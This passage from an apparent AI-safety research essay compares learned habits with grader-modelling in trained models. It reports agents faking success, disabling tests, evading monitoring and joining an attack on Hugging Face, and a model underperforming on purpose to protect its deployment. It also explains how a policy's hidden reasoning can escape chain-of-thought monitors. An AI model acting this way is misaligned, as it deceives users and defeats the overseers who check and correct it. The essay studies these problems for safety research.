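Schoen replied that the critic's view predicts models' behavior worse and worse as evidence accumulates. He cited the experiments with opposite beliefs about the grader, which OpenAI has also described, as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader wants. He also thought the critic relied too much on personal experience. Schoen's own experience was closer to Greenblatt's, and he believed most people who used the models for everyday coding saw them cheat fairly regularly.

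The critic answered that he already accepted the experiments, and that cheating in everyday coding fit his view that behavior depends on context. Schoen objected that this was a far weaker claim than the one the essay seemed to make. Schoen has a point, because the essay says that the undesirable effects of training in routine use are almost entirely reflexes, which context-dependence alone doesn't imply. But the belief experiments don't refute the essay's claim either. The main ones used unfinished o3 checkpoints, not the models people use at work. They show that training can make a policy follow its grader, but not how often a deployed model does so.

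Records of real use help reconcile these experiences. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2%, and severe evasion of monitoring at a similar rate. If every session carried an independent 2% risk of severe misrepresentation, someone who reviewed 50 sessions would have about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding no cases, while someone who reviewed 1,000 would expect to find about 20. The risk surely varies between sessions, so two users' experiences could differ much more than this.

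We can't tell from these rates how much of the misconduct was habit. In some sessions, agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which could be a claim of success they make by habit. In others, an agent reasoned that it shouldn't disable tests, then quietly disabled them. That reasoning doesn't rule out habit, because a habit can override good reasoning, as Fable 5's style seems to do.

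### Appearance, length or difficulty?

When models train on automatically checked tasks, the task usually looks graded, the model works for a long time without a person stepping in, and the problem is near the limit of the model's ability. Any of these three conditions could trigger behavior learned in training, and the critic's own work mostly lacks the first two.

One person who replied to Greenblatt thought the length of unsupervised work mattered more than whether a task looks graded. This person had written a few hundred tests and told a model to keep going until all of them passed. Hours later the model reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as "impossible" and written fixed answers for 10 others. The same person sees little misconduct when supervising closely. Greenblatt's observations also suggest that length matters. Opus 4.5 tended to give up early and exaggerate near the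 end of its 200,000-token context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and tended to do the same after about 500,000 to 700,000. A task looks about as graded late in a job as it does early on, so its appearance alone doesn't easily explain the change. However, the model might be leaving the hardest parts until last, which could also explain it.

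Greenblatt also saw more cheating when he applied more AI labor to a task, for example by running several attempts and keeping the best. Selection could explain part of this even if the model was no more likely to cheat on any one attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of cheating, and a cheating attempt always looks best. Keeping the best of ten would then produce a cheating result about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

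The evidence that models cheat more on difficult tasks is at least as good. Greenblatt found cheating much more common when a task was very hard and had no clean automatic score. He also notes that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks despite clear instructions not to. Another user watched Claude Sonnet 5 fail for hours to repair a damaged disk and thought it behaved more and more desperately. Training may encourage cheating on such tasks, because when a task has a fixed check, honestly admitting failure gets the same zero reward as any other failure, while undetected cheating gets full reward.

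Greenblatt's worst cases had no clear score, which is some evidence against the theory that models cheat when a task looks graded. But his setup had checklists, AI reviewers and planning agents that judged whether work was complete. A model could reasonably treat these as graders, especially if similar judges had scored its work in training.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked. The agents were on a graded task, working on their own and facing hard problems, so the incident fits all three explanations.

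An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving a model the same job in eight versions: looking like a test or not, with or without regular check-ins, and with an easy or a hard central problem. If appearance matters most, presenting the job as a casual message from a colleague should reduce cheating even when the job is long and hard, whereas if difficulty matters most, it should make little difference. The effect of check-ins is harder to interpret because they shorten the unsupervised work and also bring back an evaluator. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* adds that if a model's behavior depends on oversight, researchers may not be able to learn how it would act without oversight unless they can change what it believes about being overseen.

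The evidence so far suggests that these conditions act in combination. A model has little reason to cheat on an easy task, even if the task looks like an exam. When the task is hard, a visible score gives the model a reason to cheat, and working alone for a long time gives it more chances to do so.

### Which does more harm?

A habit stays close to what training reinforced and misleads people in much the same way wherever it appears. If a model always claims success, its users can learn to discount the claim. Redwood Research suspects that rote tricks, such as writing fixed answers to faulty tests, are less dangerous than reward-seeking because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar circumstances. The harm from a habit can still be large, because millions of people may receive the same overconfident answer before anyone corrects it.

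A policy that models its reader can be worse for the user, even when it makes no more mistakes. In a hypothetical example, two models each do 100 jobs, succeed at 80, and claim success at all 100. The user can check half the jobs.

| Model | Successes among 50 checked jobs | Successes among 50 unchecked jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Same habit everywhere | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Puts its effort where the user will look | 48 (96%) | 32 (64%) |

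Checking some of the first model's work gives the user a fair estimate of the rest. With the second model, the same checks lead the user to think its unchecked work is better than the first model's, when it is worse. If the user started checking more kinds of job, the second model could shift its effort again to match.

Real habits may be less even than the one in the table. A patchwork of habits that skips whatever is hard to verify, roughly what Greenblatt describes, would produce the pattern in the second row even if the system didn't model any particular reader. Greenblatt put about a 70% chance on these specific behaviors becoming much rarer within a year, or at least no longer being a leading obstacle to usefulness. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to judge.

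Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers where such behavior could lead as models become more capable. The most immediate risk it describes is that models may produce work that looks good only in the ways people can check. AI developers could then rely on safety research that is much weaker than it appears. Research on making models more capable would suffer less, because experiments and benchmarks expose more of its failures. A model could cause this harm without modeling its evaluators, or even having misaligned motives, if it lacks useful skills in areas where training gave it little feedback.

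The other risks that Redwood Research describes depend more on the policy pursuing approval. Somebody outside the company might win its cooperation by offering it reward. One copy might adopt a more ambitious goal during a long job and pass it to others through shared memory. A sufficiently capable policy might also take control of whatever produces the score to make a high score more certain. These arguments are speculative, and none of the behavior reported from ordinary use comes close to taking control of the scoring. If they are right, greater capability makes a policy that pursues approval more dangerous but hardly affects the danger from a learned habit such as boasting.

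### Could a wish for approval be easier to manage?

Among policies that pursue reward, one that wants approval only for the current task may be much safer than one with long-term aims of its own. Redwood Research argues that developers can often satisfy such a policy easily, since giving it a high score takes almost no resources. Different copies want scores for different tasks, so one copy might report another's misconduct if reporting earned a reward. Such a policy also has little reason to wait for a better opportunity, so developers should catch it misbehaving while it is still fairly weak. The critic also finds this somewhat reassuring. If large-scale training was going to produce models that try to please their graders, he would rather they cared about the current grade than about gaining influence later.

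Sensitivity to graders could even be useful, because developers might be able to redirect a model toward better criteria with only a few examples or an honest description of the new scoring. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests deliberately giving models a desire for high scores that developers can satisfy. Once a model is deployed, they would guarantee it the maximum score as long as it didn't behave dangerously, which should remove its reason to cheat.

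That plan works only if the model believes the promise. Developers might succeed in lying about rewards at first, but Redwood Research expects models that learn during use to discover the lies and stop trusting such statements. The outcome also depends on what the model counts as the current task. If it treats months of deployment as one task with a single score at the end, it has time to plan and a reason to hide its misconduct. A guaranteed score removes the reason to do good work as well as the reason to cheat, so the plan would help only with a model that has some other motive for doing the job well.

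## Can further training remove either one?

Developers can try to remove these tendencies by continuing to train the model while changing what the training rewards. Nearly all the evidence on how well this works comes from models trained against automated graders or on written examples, rather than directly on people's judgments.

### Putting a price on length

The simplest correction for a long-winded policy is to subtract something from its reward for every token it writes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested a penalty of this form:

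new reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

A larger λ increases the penalty for length. Suppose a 20-token caveat raises the reward model's score by 1 point. At λ = 4, the penalty for the caveat is 0.8, so the policy gains by including it. At λ = 8, the penalty is 1.6, and the policy does better without it.

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting four times. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. The chance that it was more confident in a correct answer than in an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions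 held steady, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the changes in both.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. The features that reward models mistakenly favor tend to occur together, so correcting for one can push the policy toward another. A simpler explanation for this particular result is that caveats and reasoning steps take up space, so a policy that has to write less may drop them, and then sound more confident and make more mistakes. Under either explanation, the developers would have replaced wordiness with overconfidence, and the policy wouldn't have needed a model of its evaluator for that to happen.

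### Why the usual check misses the exchange

Developers often check a correction by applying the edited reward model to a fixed collection of answers. But the policy they then train writes different answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on that collection can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in it.

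Their proof uses a simple case in which a reward model adds up three features, which we can call length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to the developers. In the fixed collection the three are unrelated, so removing length from the reward looks harmless. But they may be related in the answers that the starting policy writes. If β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, and each feature has a variance of 1, removing length changes the trained policy by

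change in confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β,

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β.

With β = 1, the correction lowers quality by 0.5 if the correlation between length and quality is 0.5, and raises it by 0.5 if the correlation is −0.5. The fixed collection looks identical in both cases.

They also retested a published method that adjusts a reward model's scores for length, with similar results. On one set of prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now tended to score shorter ones higher, and for three of those four, the link between score and length was stronger than before. On math problems, using the corrected scores to pick the best of several answers lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage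 points for one reward model.

A length penalty might also encourage flattery in some settings, because flattering responses can be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy didn't measurably increase in their own training runs.

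They recommend testing a correction on the policy it produces. Developers would train briefly with the corrected reward, or use it to pick the best of many answers, with at least two different starting policies. They would then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all the evidence this requires. The test can only find substitutes for the corrected habit that somebody thought to measure, and it needs a trustworthy measure of quality, which developers often lack.

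### Penalizing the action may change only the belief

A penalty for a habit acts directly on the habit by making the penalized output less likely. If a policy models its grader, the penalty can instead change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Suppose a policy falsifies a log because it expects the grader to reward finished work, and training then penalizes falsified logs. The policy could come to value honest records, or it could learn that graders reward honesty on tasks involving logs and go on doing whatever it thinks they reward. Both changes end the falsification and earn full reward, so further training on logs doesn't favor the first over the second.

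OpenAI's researchers suspect the second change may be easier, because it requires only a slight adjustment to the policy's predictions. Training on more varied tasks, the usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong thing, helps only if the policy mispredicts the grader on some of those tasks.

Monitoring after release can make this worse. Developers turn the misconduct they catch into new tests, then train until the model passes them. Suppose a model misbehaves 100 times, 70 of them while monitored. If training teaches it to behave only when monitored, the detected cases fall to zero and the other 30 continue. A habit that doesn't depend on monitoring would be easier to correct, because training against the 70 would probably reduce the 30 as well.

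### What had changed when o3 was released

OpenAI compared the late o3 checkpoint, which had received no safety training, with the model it released. The results differed widely between tests.

| Test | Reasoning about graders or oversight, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
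| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The comparison covers everything that happened between the two versions, so safety training may not account for all of each change. Still, safety training didn't remove metagaming in general. In the test of deliberate underperformance, both the reasoning and the misconduct became more common. OpenAI's researchers think the released model underperformed at least partly because a high score would have kept it from being deployed or led to it losing abilities. If so, it was trying to protect its deployment or abilities rather than win a grader's approval.

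The log test appears to have worked, but its result has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons and stopped thinking about graders because it no longer needed to. Or it may still work out what the grader wants but have learned to leave this out of its written reasoning. The fall in misaligned actions is consistent with both, because a model that silently concludes that honesty earns the reward will also act honestly. OpenAI's researchers said they were still working on a way to tell the two apart.

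Teaching the released model opposite beliefs about its grader could help decide between the two readings. Højmark and colleagues have done this with the log test, but only on o3 checkpoints without safety training. The first reading would gain support if the released model kept honest records whichever belief it was taught, and the second would gain support if the model falsified records again when it believed that the grader rewards finished work.

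Earlier work offers some evidence that training is less effective when models are aware of their graders. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues trained models to behave well and tested whether the good behavior carried over to new situations. Højmark and colleagues report that the training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training, though they call this evidence preliminary. We would expect this result if such a model learns what each grader wants and little else. To show that awareness was the cause, researchers would need to compare models that differ mainly in awareness.

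### Training against the warning signs

Developers could instead penalize the model for reasoning about its grader. OpenAI's researchers warn that training against the chain of thought or against probes may only make a model better at avoiding detection. Suppose, for example, thinking about the grader raises a policy's average reward from 0.7 to 0.8, and a monitor subtracts 0.2 whenever it sees such thinking in the chain of thought. The policy then averages 0.6 if the monitor sees the thinking, 0.7 if it doesn't think about the grader, and 0.8 if it does so undetected, so the highest reward goes to hidden thinking.

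| What the policy does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Thinks about the grader in writing | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Doesn't think about the grader | 0.7 |
| Thinks about the grader without writing it down, or in words the monitor misses | 0.8 |

The penalty makes open reasoning the worst option, but hidden reasoning still earns the most reward. If the policy happens to produce text in which the reasoning is harder to recognize, training will reinforce it, so the policy doesn't need to plan any concealment. Such text could include odd terms like the o3 checkpoints' "watchers".

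Penalizing a probe's reading has the same weakness, because the network could carry the same information in a different pattern of activations. If the thinking brings no extra reward and is hard to hide, a penalty may actually remove it. But developers would need a measure they hadn't trained against to find out, so OpenAI's researchers are using models' reasoning to check other detection methods while it is still readable.

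### Giving permission in advance

Another approach, inoculation prompting, still lets the model use the exploit during training but changes what it learns from it. When the instructions forbid altering the tests but training rewards it, the model also learns to disobey instructions. Inoculation prompting adds a line to the training prompt that permits or requests the exploit, so altering the tests counts as obedience. Developers leave the line out when they use the model, and hope it will then behave as though it had never learned to disobey.

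The worry behind this method is that learning to cheat can spread into worse behavior. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) summarizes an Anthropic study of this problem, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). Models that had learned to exploit their graders became misaligned on other tasks too. Ordinary safety training with human feedback removed the misalignment from tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent. Inoculation prompting reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude.

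Permission also removes the conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers have asked for. A policy that modeled its grader would then not be trained to follow the grader over its developers. It would still be trained to predict the grader, so inoculation may limit the harm from evaluator modeling without removing the modeling itself.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for misalignment that returns when a prompt resembles the training prompts. In one experiment, they trained models to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that told them to do so. They then asked unrelated questions. When the original prompt was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if it had trained on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Written reasoning in the training data helped as well. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4%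 in the basic version of the experiment, but 3.1% when the training examples included the reasoning behind each wrong answer. (Part of that fall came from using different examples, since the rate was 6.3% with the same answers and the reasoning removed.)

Harmless prompts could bring back the bad behavior too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The resulting models gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not. In another experiment, they trained models to give answers that matched Hitler's biography when the prompt asked for "an unexpected character". Some of these models later claimed to be Hitler even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

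A policy that had learned to misbehave only with permission should have obeyed that last prompt. These models seem to have learned something closer to a habit triggered by familiar wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up word in place of an ordinary permission and similarly found that prompts negating the permission often still brought out the misaligned behavior. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that how strongly a prompt triggers the behavior depends on how closely its activations resemble those from the training prompt. This resemblance is a better predictor than similarity between the texts, so shared words aren't the whole explanation.

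The problem also varies between models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the experiment on wrong trivia answers with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned responses out of 721 under harmless prompts. Dubiński and colleagues had reported a similarly low rate for that model.

These experiments used small amounts of imitation training, mostly on answers worse than gaming a test. Anthropic's models learned by reinforcement from their own outputs and reasoned throughout, and both conditions reduced the problem in the smaller experiments. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead added the permission to finished transcripts and trained a model to imitate them, misalignment came back, especially on agent tasks. But they measured the 75–90% reduction without the permission in the prompt, so we can't infer from it how the models would respond to a user who innocently writes something similar,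 such as "do whatever it takes to make these tests pass".

### When the evaluator is corrected

Suppose the developers find the error in their evaluator and fix it. A policy with a habit has to unlearn it by trial and error, and the stronger the habit, the slower this is. Take the invented policy that writes firmly, and suppose the corrected raters accept 60% of its hedged answers and 30% of its firm ones. If a single parameter sets the odds of a firm answer, and p is the probability of one, the average pressure toward hedging is

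p(1 − p) × (0.6 − 0.3).

This is 0.027 at p = 0.9 but about 0.0003 at p = 0.999, or 90 times weaker, because the policy then hedges only once in a thousand answers and training has almost nothing to reinforce. If developers know which habit they want to replace, they can train on written examples of hedged answers instead of waiting for the policy to produce them.

A policy that models its evaluator may change its behavior as soon as it is told what the evaluator now rewards. In Højmark and colleagues' study, for example, a late o3 checkpoint mostly kept its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty. This speed is an advantage if the new criteria are right and the policy expects them to apply wherever it is used.

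The advantage is only apparent if the policy expects the correction to apply in some places and not in others. Imagine two models that falsely claim success on 40% of their jobs, and a developer who corrects the grader for programming tests. After some training, the model with the habit makes false claims on 20% of all jobs. The model that follows its grader makes none on jobs that look graded and still makes them on 40% of the rest. On the developer's tests, the second model wins by 0% to 20%. If only a tenth of real jobs look graded, its rate in use is

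0.1 × 0% + 0.9 × 40% = 36%,

against 20% for the model with the habit.

This example favors the habit by assuming that training weakens it equally everywhere. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat. Misaligned answers to ordinary questions almost disappeared, but they were about ten times as common when the prompt asked for answers in a code format. Even that rate was only 0.41%, so most of the bad behavior had gone. Mixing the good and bad examples together instead hid much more of the misalignment. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions and 25% of the time with the code format.

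The quick improvement can also mislead developers if the corrected evaluator has errors of its own, because measuring progress with that same evaluator won't reveal a new exploit. They would need a more careful evaluator that the policy has no reason to expect, and jobs that don't look graded. They could also teach a copy of the corrected policy that the old grader is back in use. If the false claims return in that copy, training had changed the policy's beliefs about its grader but not its willingness to follow the grader.
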